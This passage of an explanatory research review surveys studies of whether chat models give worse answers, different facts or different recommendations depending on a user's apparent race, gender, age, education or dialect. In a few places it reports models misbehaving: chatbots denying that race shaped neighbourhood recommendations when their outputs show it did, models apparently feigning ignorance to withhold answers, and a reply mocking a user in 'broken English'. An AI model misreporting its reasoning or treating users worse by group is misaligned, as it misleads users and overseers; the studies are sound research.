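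Claude's reply to the ovulation question resembles these cases, so some of the apparent penalty for low education may be a reaction to the mismatch between a villager's hobbies and an exam question. The mismatch can't fully explain Claude's results, because Claude's accuracy also differed between biographies with identical hobbies. Stronger models generally varied less with the user's description, but none of these experiments tested models released in 2026.

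### When only the name changes

The studies of biographies mostly measure what models do with stated attributes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the model has to infer the attribute from the user's first name. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took about 1.1 million real requests to ChatGPT and generated new answers to each as though the user had a different first name. The model received the name through ChatGPT's memory or through a profile such as "My name is Ashley." The names suggested two genders and four races, and the requests covered 66 tasks, from debugging code to writing cover letters.

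GPT-4o rated the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. In a random sample of English chats answered by GPT-4o mini, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race.

They also looked for harmful stereotypes, using pairs of answers to the same request. One request asked for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. Giving education to Mary and engineering to John could count as a harmful stereotype, but the same pair can arise by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs:

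net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

If both names get education half the time, then 25% of random pairs are stereotyped, 25% are reversed, and the net rate is zero. If Mary gets education 60% of the time and John 40%, then 36% of pairs are stereotyped (0.6 × 0.6), 16% are reversed (0.4 × 0.4), and the net rate is 20%.

For gender, the net rate on random chats was below 0.1% in every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, particularly writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The newer models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings for race were generally lower than for gender, except in travel, where a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

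The study is much closer to ordinary use than tests that put a biography before an exam question, but OpenAI was testing its own products and chose the data, the criteria and the judge. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same private chats, although OpenAI published instructions for running it on other chats. If the judge overlooks a type of error, the study cannot detect differences in how often that error occurs. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with people's ratings, at 0.86, but the correlation was 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people.

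The model was also instructed to make little use of the name. The message containing the user's profile described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests and told the model to acknowledge it only when it was directly related to the request. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory. The null result on quality is therefore good evidence about how ChatGPT treated names in 2024, but weaker evidence about models without such an instruction.

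Eloundou and colleagues point out that changing a name leaves the rest of the message unchanged. People from different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and this method cannot detect how a model responds to those cues.

### When only the wording changes

Other researchers rewrite the question and say nothing about the user, so the model has to infer any attribute. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), models did worse on questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, when the questions were converted to African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. It fell only slightly on tests of symbolic and logical reasoning.

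*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also found lower accuracy for several dialects. Its largest losses, of 7 to 20 percentage points on MMLU for Singaporean and African American English, are based only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This overstates the effect of dialect, because some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and a model that guesses again will get some of them wrong in any dialect.

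A more recent model also scored lower on questions written in second-language English. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on MMLU in the original wording, 73.7% in a version imitating French speakers and 68.8% in one imitating Arabic speakers. Heavy typos alone lowered the score only to 80.8%. If the rewritten questions still mean the same thing, losses this large would put many users at a disadvantage. But the answer to an exam question can depend on one technical term or a "not", and a rewrite that makes that word unclear makes the question harder for any reader.

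In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used real requests, mostly for help with writing. They had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at four levels of fluency on five dimensions: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then collected answers from 34 models with publicly available weights. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over into the answers, but requests with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same respects.

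Another model scored the overall quality of answers on a five-point scale. Scores rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-level improvement in a dimension, while a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher on average. If every step counts equally, going from the lowest level to the highest on the most influential dimension adds 3 × 0.14 = 0.42 points, as much as a hundredfold increase in model size.

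Part of this gap may arise because some requests contained less information. At the lowest level of content, the translating model had to make the ideas vague or even off-topic, so the answering model received less information. Human raters gave a sample of 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, which is good but suggests some meaning may have been lost. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones.

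A user's writing style can also suggest low education. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tests models across different writing styles, found that personas described as "less than high school-educated" reduced performance by up to 25% on several models and tasks.

Dialect does not always make answers worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated race or nationality with those of dialect on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models completed opening phrases from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. Stating "I'm Black Male" increased refusals and produced text less similar to the article. Instructions written in African American or Singaporean English cut refusals to nearly zero and produced text slightly closer to the article than instructions in standard English did. That text was also more negative, especially on politics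 and religion.

The paper suggests that safety training taught the models to be careful around explicit identity words, which dialect does not contain. But each dialect appeared in only one template, and the one for African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this." The models may have responded to the casual tone, which many people of any race use.

### Medical questions

In medicine, models can do worse for high-status users, so low status alone cannot explain the differences in quality. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well two models predicted harmful effects of drugs for 25 sociodemographic personas, whose attributes were apparently stated. GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated personas. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a model specialised in medicine, did substantially worse for people with postgraduate degrees or private insurance than for those with less education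 or unstable housing.

The effect of wording is harder to test in medical questions, because wording can carry medical information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains patient messages rewritten to sound more uncertain or more colourful, or to swap or remove the patient's gender, along with treatment decisions from models and clinicians. If the clinicians also treat a hesitant patient differently, the model may be responding to something medically relevant.

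*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports how accurately models and clinicians triaged cases that omitted the patient's gender. GPT-4o averaged 82.8%, close to the clinicians' 83.5%, while DeepSeek averaged 55.4%. Determining whether gender makes a model's answers better or worse requires comparing these scores with its scores on the same cases with gender included.

### Why answers might get worse

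One possible cause of these differences is training on human ratings, which adjusts chat models towards answers that people rate highly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, like Perez and colleagues before them, suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give such answers to users who resemble those raters. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users only on the questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses. This loosely fits the explanation, but Claude did not show the same pattern.

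The same kind of training can also reduce differences, so it may remove one kind while creating another. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that usually uses such ratings, and found that it cut harmful gender stereotypes to about a fifth of their previous rate.

Imitation could explain the mockery. A language model first learns to continue text, and in stories and forums people often answer in the style of whoever spoke to them. One of Claude's replies opened with a stage direction about speaking in "simple, broken English", as if Claude were writing a character. A user's name had a similar effect on an early version of GPT-4o mini, before reinforcement learning. When the question was "What is 44:4", its answer to a user named Melissa was about adults and infants, and its answer to a user named Anthony was about chromosomes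 and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered 11 to both.

Some questions may be harder for the model to process. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. Perplexity rose most for Singaporean English, the dialect with the largest loss of accuracy. A model that processes unfamiliar grammar poorly would give worse answers even if it inferred nothing about the writer. Unfamiliar grammar cannot explain Claude's results with biographies, because the exam questions did not change.

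A user model would predict lower accuracy in both situations, because the language model could infer low education from a biography or from the wording of a question and answer accordingly. But none of these studies of quality removed an attribute from a model's activations to see whether accuracy recovered. The claims of ignorance in *Who's Asking?* suggest that some models withhold answers they could give. Similarly, stated identities in an earlier experiment changed a model's answers but left its internal information about the truth largely intact.

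The experiment by Haq and Saldías nearly separates the last two explanations, because only the instruction was in dialect and the Wikipedia phrase stayed in standard English. The answers came slightly closer to the articles, which suggests that inferring the user's race from dialect isn't enough to make answers worse. Completing a sentence from Wikipedia is easy, though. A stronger test would put the dialect in an earlier message, follow it with an exam question in standard English, and repeat the question with the attribute's direction removed from the activations.

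## Differences in what users are told and recommended

If a model suggests Howard University to one applicant and Boston College to another, it may have given both sound advice. Models in Yan and colleagues' experiment also recommended different films after cues to race or age. Differences in factual claims are more serious than differences in recommendations. If a model tells one user that climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and tells another that it isn't, it has misinformed one of them.

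Sensible people can disagree about whether to see a doctor after a few nights of bad sleep, or what starting salary to ask for. But the answer should depend on the symptom or the job, so if a model's answers differ by the user's race or gender, that difference still needs an explanation.

### Universities and neighbourhoods

An applicant might tell a chatbot that she is Black, or mention only that she volunteers with an organization serving Black communities. To compare such cases, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, had seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. They generated about 120,000 requests from templates, with varying test scores, budgets and preferences. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others contained one of these signals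 for a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian user:

- a statement, such as "keep in mind, I am Black"
- an activity, interest or organization that people associate with the group
- grammar from a dialect associated with the group

The researchers looked up the racial makeup of each recommended place in US government statistics. They then averaged the user's own group's share of the population over the n places in an answer:

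mean share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If a Black user gets three neighbourhoods that are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the mean share is 30%.

Stating a race raised the mean share most. Mentioning activities or organizations associated with a race raised it less, though the difference was consistently significant, and dialect had a minimal effect. White users, however, got much the same places whatever they disclosed, and users who gave no sign of their race got similar ones. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that non-White users have to reveal more about themselves than White users do to get suggestions that fit them.

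"Keep in mind" makes the statement close to a request, so the user may well have wanted the shift, but it could still serve her badly. Llama 3.1 70B evidently kept recommending the same few neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black. Those neighbourhoods contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents, compared with over half for the ones Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended.

The applicant who mentions volunteering made no such request. The model may have inferred that she is Black, or it may have looked for places where she could continue volunteering, and the templates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

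After each answer, the researchers asked the chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The chatbots almost always answered yes when non-White users had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when users had only implied it. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that each of four chatbots recommended to Black users.

| Chatbot | User gave no sign of race | Chatbot denied using race | Chatbot said it used race |
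|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

Even when these chatbots denied using race, the Black share was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than for users who gave no sign of their race. For universities, the gap was at most 2 points. The denials were therefore wrong on average, but any single one may have been right, because many answers could have been the same without any sign of the user's race. When asked afterward whether it used race, a chatbot writes more text about the conversation so far, with no log of its own computation to consult.

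The chatbots' descriptions of the places also varied. When users described the same transport needs and differed only in dialect, the descriptions put more emphasis on subways and buses for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users and cars for Asian users. When users stated their race, the chatbots told Asian applicants more about STEM-focused universities and Black applicants more about agricultural ones. The emphasis on agriculture may come from the universities' names, since several historically Black universities have "Agricultural" in theirs. All these words were the most distinctive of each group's answers, but not necessarily common in them.

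### A sport in the system prompt

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much a sport in the system prompt shifted GPT-5's choice between a job people associate with men and one they associate with women. The job pairs came from WinoBias, a dataset for testing gender bias. GPT-5 chose the job associated with men in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and in 62.5% when it was associated with women (±5.3 points each). However, it declined over 98% of requests that stated a gender.

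On these figures, the sport changed about 20 in every 100 choices, though GPT-5 chose the male-typed job more often with either kind of sport. However, the caption to the researchers' chart describes the figures as the fraction of "stereotypical" recommendations, which could mean jobs stereotypical for the user's inferred gender. In that case, after a female-associated sport, GPT-5 would have chosen the female-typed job 62.5% of the time and the male-typed job only 37.5%, and the sport's effect would be about 45 percentage points.

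Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that mentioning a sport led to as much stereotyping as stating a gender. They compare their sport result with figures from GPT-OSS 20B, which were 68.1% for users who said they were men and 61.8% for users who said they were women. If both figures are percentages of male-typed jobs, the model's choices for men and women differed by about 6 points, and the margins of error overlap. The sport and the stated gender were tested on different models, so these numbers cannot show that the two cues are equally strong.

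A forced choice also magnifies slight preferences. A model that slightly favours engineering has to name engineering and leave out nursing, whereas a list of career ideas can include both. In a more open test, GPT-OSS suggested sports to users who gave only a name. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones.

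### The same questions after real conversations

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same new questions to the end of real conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves. They used all 8,011 conversations, by 1,396 people, and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer the questions.

The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each included the information needed to answer it, and a doctor checked that the advice on the medical symptoms shouldn't depend on the user's demographics. The salary questions called for a number. The others called for a yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

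The study measured sensitivity, the share of questions on which a model answered one group significantly differently from a reference group, such as White users or men. It also measured bias, defined here as a difference that runs in the same direction across all the questions on a subject. On some subjects, more than half the questions were sensitive to whether a user was Black or White, or a woman or a man. At the significance threshold used, about 5% of questions would appear sensitive by chance alone.

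| Subject | Differences that ran in the same direction across questions |
|---|---|
| Salary | Both models recommended less to non-White users than to White users; Llama 3 recommended more to women than to men |
| Medical | Both models were more likely to send most non-White groups to a doctor than White users; Qwen3 was less likely to send non-binary users than men |
| Legal | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men |
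| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified |
| Political facts | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users |

When one model treated a group differently on medical or political questions, the other tended to as well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.81 respectively. On legal questions the correlation was −0.52, so groups that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable answers from the other.

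The differences were small. The largest gap in average salary was just over $400. On the other subjects, the differences by gender and ethnicity that the researchers plot stay within roughly 0.1 in log-odds, the scale on which the function σ converts a number into a probability. Adding 0.1 to an answer that starts at 50% gives

σ(0 + 0.1) ≈ 0.525,

so "yes" rises from 50% to 52.5%. An answer that starts at 95% rises only to about 95.5%.

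Most users would therefore get the same facts whatever their group. A model that always gives its more probable answer will switch from yes to no only if the probability of yes falls below 50%. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers chose the ones each model was least certain about, where a small change in probability is most likely to change the answer. This makes an influence easier to detect, but it probably overstates how often answers would change on ordinary questions.

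The paper's title attributes the differences in answers to how people talk, but the conversations also differed in topic. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for whether participants were told to discuss their values, a controversial subject or anything they liked, but not for the specific topic. They also did not check which features of the conversations changed the answers.

### The size of the gaps, and the role of topic

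*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* provides the best evidence that these gaps matter less than the headlines suggest. Neplenbroek and colleagues put 50 of Kearney and colleagues' questions on each subject to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used the PRISM conversations and another 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants live in India and the United States. They recorded the models' actual answers, not the probabilities.

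Differences between groups were common. Of 240 combinations of model, subject, demographic attribute and collection, 136 showed a significant one. They occurred most often for salary and political questions and least often for legal ones. But they were small even between the two groups that were furthest apart:

| Subject | Average significant gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $342 | $883 |
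| Benefits | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Legal | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

The medical and political averages fell between those for benefits and legal questions. Two points correspond to one question in 50. Individual conversations differed far more, by up to $20,000 in recommended salary and up to 50 points on other subjects.

Gaps this small can be statistically significant because the collections are so large. Gemma's salary recommendations for two PRISM users differed by about $1,650 on average. If the recommendations follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about $1,460. With 4,000 conversations in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

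1,460 × √(2 / 4,000) ≈ $33,

and a gap of $100 is enough to be significant. The same spread helps put the average gap of $342 in proportion. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one from the higher-paid group gets the higher recommendation about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The real uncertainty is probably larger than $33. The significance test appears to treat every conversation as a separate observation, but PRISM participants contributed more than five conversations each on average, and participants in the other collection contributed more than 20. A few unusual participants can therefore produce a gap that looks statistically significant.

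Topic was generally the best predictor on every subject, not only salary, where luxury travel went with higher recommendations and job hunting with lower ones. Emotion, politeness and readability mattered less. On the other subjects:

- users who had discussed job hunting were more likely to hear that they qualified for benefits, and users who had discussed luxuries were less likely to
- users who had discussed pets were more likely to hear that they should see a doctor
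- users who had brought up racism or *The Handmaid's Tale* got more liberal answers to factual political questions
- after conversations about abortion, Gemma gave more favourable legal answers and Qwen less favourable ones

The first of these differences seems unjustified. People looking for work are more likely to need benefits, but the questions already contained the facts that determine eligibility. The political answers differ in the facts they state, and this difference doesn't require the model to infer the user's race, age or gender.

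Average recommendations can differ between groups even when the model does not infer anyone's demographics. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have talked about job hunting, which lowers the salary the model recommends to them by $2,000. The average recommendation then falls by $400 for the first group and $200 for the second, creating a $200 gap even though the model treats every job hunter alike.

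The topics users discussed may explain part of what Kearney and colleagues found. In PRISM, non-White users discussed job hunting more than White users did, which would lower the average salary recommended to them. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and the models told them more often to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

However, a feature can explain most of the variation between conversations without explaining the gaps between groups. Adding topics to the statistical models reduced the influence of demographics by about 15%. The reduction averaged about 9% for PRISM, where participants wrote their own opening messages, and about 21% for the other collection, where most received one at random. A randomly assigned topic can't be a proxy for a demographic group, so part of the reduction must have another cause, such as chance or the way the statistical method divides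 credit among many predictors. Finer topic categories might explain more.

Inferences about users could explain some of the remaining differences, but the models were bad at making them. Probe scores were low on these conversations, and Kimi K2.6 never guessed that a PRISM user was 55 or older. One instruction helped only on political questions, where it cut the number of significant gaps from 16 to 9. The average salary gap barely changed, going from $334 to $336.

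### How the choice of cue changes the conclusion

One might expect constructed cues to produce the same gaps as real conversations, only larger. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this by giving seven models the same 1,666 questions with six different cues to a user's age, gender or race. The models were Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of various sizes and GPT-4o mini. The cues were:

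- a name, in either the system prompt or the user's message
- a statement of the attribute, in either place
- an earlier conversation, either a real one from PRISM or one that a language model had written

The questions included Kearney and colleagues' five subjects, medical claims to judge true or false, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and requests for writing on political issues. These eight tasks and three attributes gave 24 combinations for each cue. Groups differed significantly in one of the 24 combinations when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real conversation, and in 20 when it was a statement in the user's message.

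Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Real conversations produced significant differences in nine combinations, and in only two of those did any other cue produce the same differences. They produced none in 15 combinations, but at least one other cue did in 12 of those. A researcher who used only statements would report far more bias than one who used only names, even with the same models and questions.

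A claim that chat models favour or disadvantage older people means little unless it specifies the age cue and the model. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older groups and told them to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite on both measures using real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues, using many of the same conversations with different models, found slightly lower recommended salaries for younger users.

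Yet Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues' effects on answers. The two findings are compatible. A model's advice on whether to see a doctor depends much more on the symptom than on the user, so its answers are similar under any cue. Differences between groups are a small part of the total variation, so they can change completely while the overall correlation stays high.

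The count of nine is uncertain because the study used only five real conversations for each of ten groups and did not match their topics. Thousands of answers depended on those 50 conversations. If one of the five people in a group had been talking about luxury travel, the effect of that topic could look like an effect of the group. The study shows convincingly that conclusions vary with the cue, but it gives much weaker evidence about which groups fare better after real conversations.

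In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used more real conversations and added dialect as a cue. They sent 14.8 million medical, salary and legal prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The cues suggested that users were Black or White, and men or women. The pattern of answers was almost the same across groups when the cue was held fixed (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar across cues when the group was held fixed (0.66).

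For each of the nine combinations of model and subject, the researchers checked which race got the better outcome. In eight of them, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, and the same was true of gender. If they had tested race with one cue at a time, about a third of the results would have been the opposite of what most of the other cues showed.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer each user's race. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing a cue that the user was Black for which the model answered "Black". The ranges cover results from different sources of names.

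| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| First name | 4.7–11.2 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Real conversation | below 2 | below 2 |

Models can encode attributes that they don't name when asked, so these figures may understate what they inferred. Still, the models' guesses about users predicted their answers better than the cues did. For the same question, GPT-5.2's recommended salary differed by $1,239 between users it guessed were Black and users it guessed were White. When users were grouped by the race the cue was meant to suggest, the difference was $238 and not statistically significant.

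OLMo never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. A model can evidently respond to how a question is written without drawing any conclusion about who wrote it, or at least any that it reports.

### Constructed cues and natural conversations

Three of these studies drew salary questions from the same set, so their results are roughly comparable.

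| Study | Source of the cue | Largest reported gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Kearney and colleagues | Real conversation | Just over $400 |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Real conversation | $883 |
| Weeber and colleagues | Stated age | Up to $5,000 |

The models also differed, but two independent teams, which tested five models in total, found gaps below $1,000 after real conversations. This is good evidence that demographic gaps on closed questions are small after a single chat. The gaps are all much smaller than the 141% increase in salary advice that one researcher produced through steering. They can still matter in total, because if a model wrongly tells members of one group that they don't qualify for a benefit in even one extra case out of 50, many people may never apply.

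Constructed cues probably exaggerate the effect of cues in a single ordinary chat. A template gives the model one clear signal and little else, while a real conversation may contain several weak, conflicting ones. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may also take a stated attribute as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer. This could explain why Kantharuban and colleagues' recommendations changed so much after "keep in mind, I am Black". It can't explain why they changed after a mention of volunteering, or why GPT-5's job choices changed with a sport.

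Constructed cues may be more realistic for products with memory, because the model also receives short notes in those products, such as a first name or a favourite sport. Names alone seem to have little effect in such notes. Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences when a name was in the system prompt, and OpenAI's researchers found very low rates of harmful stereotypes when they changed names in requests to ChatGPT. Several notes that all suggest the same group could have a larger effect, as six stereotyped topics did in an earlier experiment. None of the studies tested notes that a product had compiled about a real person.

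Tests with real conversations have not covered most kinds of recommendations. Kearney et al. and Neplenbroek et al. allowed only yes, no or a number as an answer, and participants did not write the final question. Weeber et al. used open-ended requests for political writing and seldom found differences between groups, but they measured only whether the text favoured or opposed a policy. A list of universities or careers can vary in many more ways. Researchers could request such a list after each PRISM conversation and compare users who had discussed the same topic. This would show whether the racial and gender patterns found by Kantharuban et al. and by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also appear when researchers have not added demographic cues.

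## Personalization, stereotyping and discrimination told apart

Researchers disagree about whether a chat model should answer men and women differently when nobody has asked it to. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that listen to a user's voice and reply aloud. For the request "Help me pick workout clothes for the gym," its sample of appropriate replies has the model suggest tank tops and shorts to a man's voice, and sports bras and leggings to a woman's. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) accepts such tailoring only if the user has requested it, so the same reply can score well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

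### What the words mean

Personalization means fitting an answer to the individual user. For example, a model can recommend an accessory for a camera the user owns without information about the user's gender or income.

Stereotyping means attributing a characteristic to someone because of a group they belong to, or seem to. A chat model can do this in two steps. It infers that the writer is a girl because they mention dance class, then infers that she would like nursing because she is a girl. Ambilduke and colleagues point out that a stereotype need not be false or harmful. They reserve "stereotypical bias" for the harmful kind, which draws unwarranted conclusions about a person's abilities, preferences or social role.

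Economists speak of statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual partly by a group average, because the individual's own characteristics are hard to observe. It requires no dislike of the group. In its simplest form,

estimate = r × (what the person's own message suggests) + (1 − r) × (group average),

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the message is. Suppose a model estimates how much a user knows about a subject on a scale of 0 to 100. Two users write messages that each suggest 70, but other cues lead the model to take one for a school-leaver (average 40) and the other for a graduate (average 60). If r is 0.5, the estimates are 55 and 65, so two equally knowledgeable messages get explanations at different levels. If r is 0.9, the estimates are 67 and 69. Statistical discrimination can give the best estimate on average and still treat people differently who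 have shown exactly the same knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* begins with a broader definition, under which discriminating against someone means disadvantaging them because of a trait, whether or not doing so is wrong. A disadvantage in one respect is enough, so an employer who fires a woman for being a woman discriminates against her even if she soon finds a better job. Firing a man in the mistaken belief that he is a woman is also sex discrimination. By the same reasoning, so is giving a boy worse career advice because he seems to be a girl.

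Direct and indirect discrimination differ in how the trait leads to the disadvantage. An employer who fires women because they are women discriminates directly. Firing everyone under 5′10″ is a candidate for indirect discrimination because far more women than men would lose their jobs, though the employer may never think about sex. On one common view, discrimination is direct when a representation of the trait helps explain the disadvantage, whatever anyone intended.

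If a chat model recommends a lower salary because it has encoded the user as a woman, the case resembles direct discrimination. If it recommends less to anyone who has discussed job hunting, and women discuss job hunting more than men do, the case resembles indirect discrimination. Patching or ablating the encoded attribute can help tell the two apart. Some philosophers would count neither as discrimination, because they require the trait to be part of someone's reason for acting, and it is unclear whether a model has reasons in that sense.

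A proxy is a feature that stands in for a trait because the two are correlated. Height is a proxy for sex in the firing rule if the employer chose it to get rid of women. Dance class is a proxy for gender when it moves nursing up a list of careers, but not when it moves choreography up. Height would be a perfect proxy if every woman were under 5′10″ and every man were over it. Philosophers dispute whether using a perfect proxy is direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or neither. Cues in a chat are never perfect proxies, so using them as proxies also affects people who don't have the trait.

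### Three standards of equal treatment

A chat model could treat its users equally in at least three senses:

- **Same answer:** people who make the same request get the same answer, apart from random variation.
- **Equal quality:** answers may differ, but they are equally accurate, complete and respectful, and the model refuses equally often.
- **Equal fit:** answers serve each person's own needs equally well, which may require different content.

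Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating groups identically. They argue that identical treatment is sometimes a mistake. The US draft, for example, has applied only to men, yet some models deny legal differences of this kind. A US shop that bans headwear can apply the ban to an applicant's baseball cap but may have to make an exception for a hijab.

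Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups and half for equal treatment. They score models on two measures:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Suppose a model distinguishes between groups on every question and picks the right group whenever there is one. On 1,000 questions that have a right group and 1,000 that don't, its DiffAware is 1,000 / 1,000 = 1, but its CtxtAware is only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5. A model has to score well on both measures to show that it can identify when groups differ in a way that matters.

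In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may fail such questions because they default to equal treatment as the easier rule. The researchers had ten models first decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer. Compared with four single-step prompting methods, this gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-dataset combinations. DiffAware also rises when a model simply makes more distinctions, so a higher score alone does not establish better judgement.

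Some of the correct answers rest on contestable values, such as support for efforts to recruit more Black Americans as college teachers. The questions are also about people described in the text, not the user. But the same habit could affect users, since a model told to be fair might omit symptoms that matter for one sex.

### Changing only the cue

The standard test for unequal treatment changes the cue and leaves the rest of the request alone. Social scientists used it long before chat models existed. In one experiment that Eloundou and colleagues cite, researchers sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with names such as Emily or Greg got a 50% higher rate of callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. For a chat model, the test has three steps:

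1. Generate many answers to a request that contains a cue to one group.
2. Replace the cue with one that suggests another group, and generate as many answers again.
3. Compare the two batches, then subtract the difference that arises by chance between two batches with the same cue.

effect of the cue = D(cue 1, cue 2) − D(cue 1, cue 1 again)

D can be any measure of difference, such as the gap in recommended salary, in the share of lists that include nursing, or in quality as rated by a judge who doesn't know who asked. The choice of D determines which standard the test applies. Testing for equal quality requires a rating of each answer, and testing for equal fit also requires knowing what each user wanted.

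A single request is not enough to show whether a model treats users differently because of their names. When Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "5" ECE projects, the user's name affected whether it interpreted "ECE" as education or engineering, but not when they asked for "some" projects. They compared only replies to a user's first message, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next.

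One of the test's deeper problems is overdetermination, which philosophers know from arguments about whether someone would have lost a job "but for" her sex. If a pupil mentions both dance class and a girls' school, either might be enough for the model to encode "girl". Swapping dance for wrestling might then not change the answer, even though the model is using gender.

When testing whether an answer depends on a user's inferred gender, it can be unclear what to hold constant. Replacing dance with wrestling as the cue also changes the user's hobby. A first name is a cleaner cue because few requests depend on it.

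A made-up example shows how the standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 80% of people who make typos in a question about loans want a plain explanation and 20% want a technical one, while the proportions are reversed among people who make no typos. A judge rates the answers' quality from 0 to 10. Fit is the share of people who get the kind of explanation they want.

| Answer policy | Do typos change the answer? | Quality: typos / no typos | Fit: typos / no typos |
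|---|---|---|---|
| Technical for everyone | No | 9 / 9 | 20% / 80% |
| Plain after typos, otherwise technical | Yes | 9 / 9 | 80% / 80% |
| The same, but the plain version omits the late-payment penalty | Yes | 6 / 9 | 80% / 80% |
| Plain or technical at random | No | 9 / 9 | 50% / 50% |

A model that gives everyone the technical version passes the same-answer test, but that version suits few of the people who make typos. Giving those people a plain version instead fails the test, though the answers then suit both groups equally well. If the plain version leaves out the penalty, it also fails on quality.

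The random policy passes all three tests, but it suits fewer people in both groups than adapting to typos does. Equality between groups doesn't measure how good the answers are. Group averages also don't show which individuals are poorly served. Adapting to typos gives the wrong version to everyone who makes typos but wants a technical explanation. Serving each person equally well is a much harder standard to meet than serving the groups equally well on average.

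### Six requests

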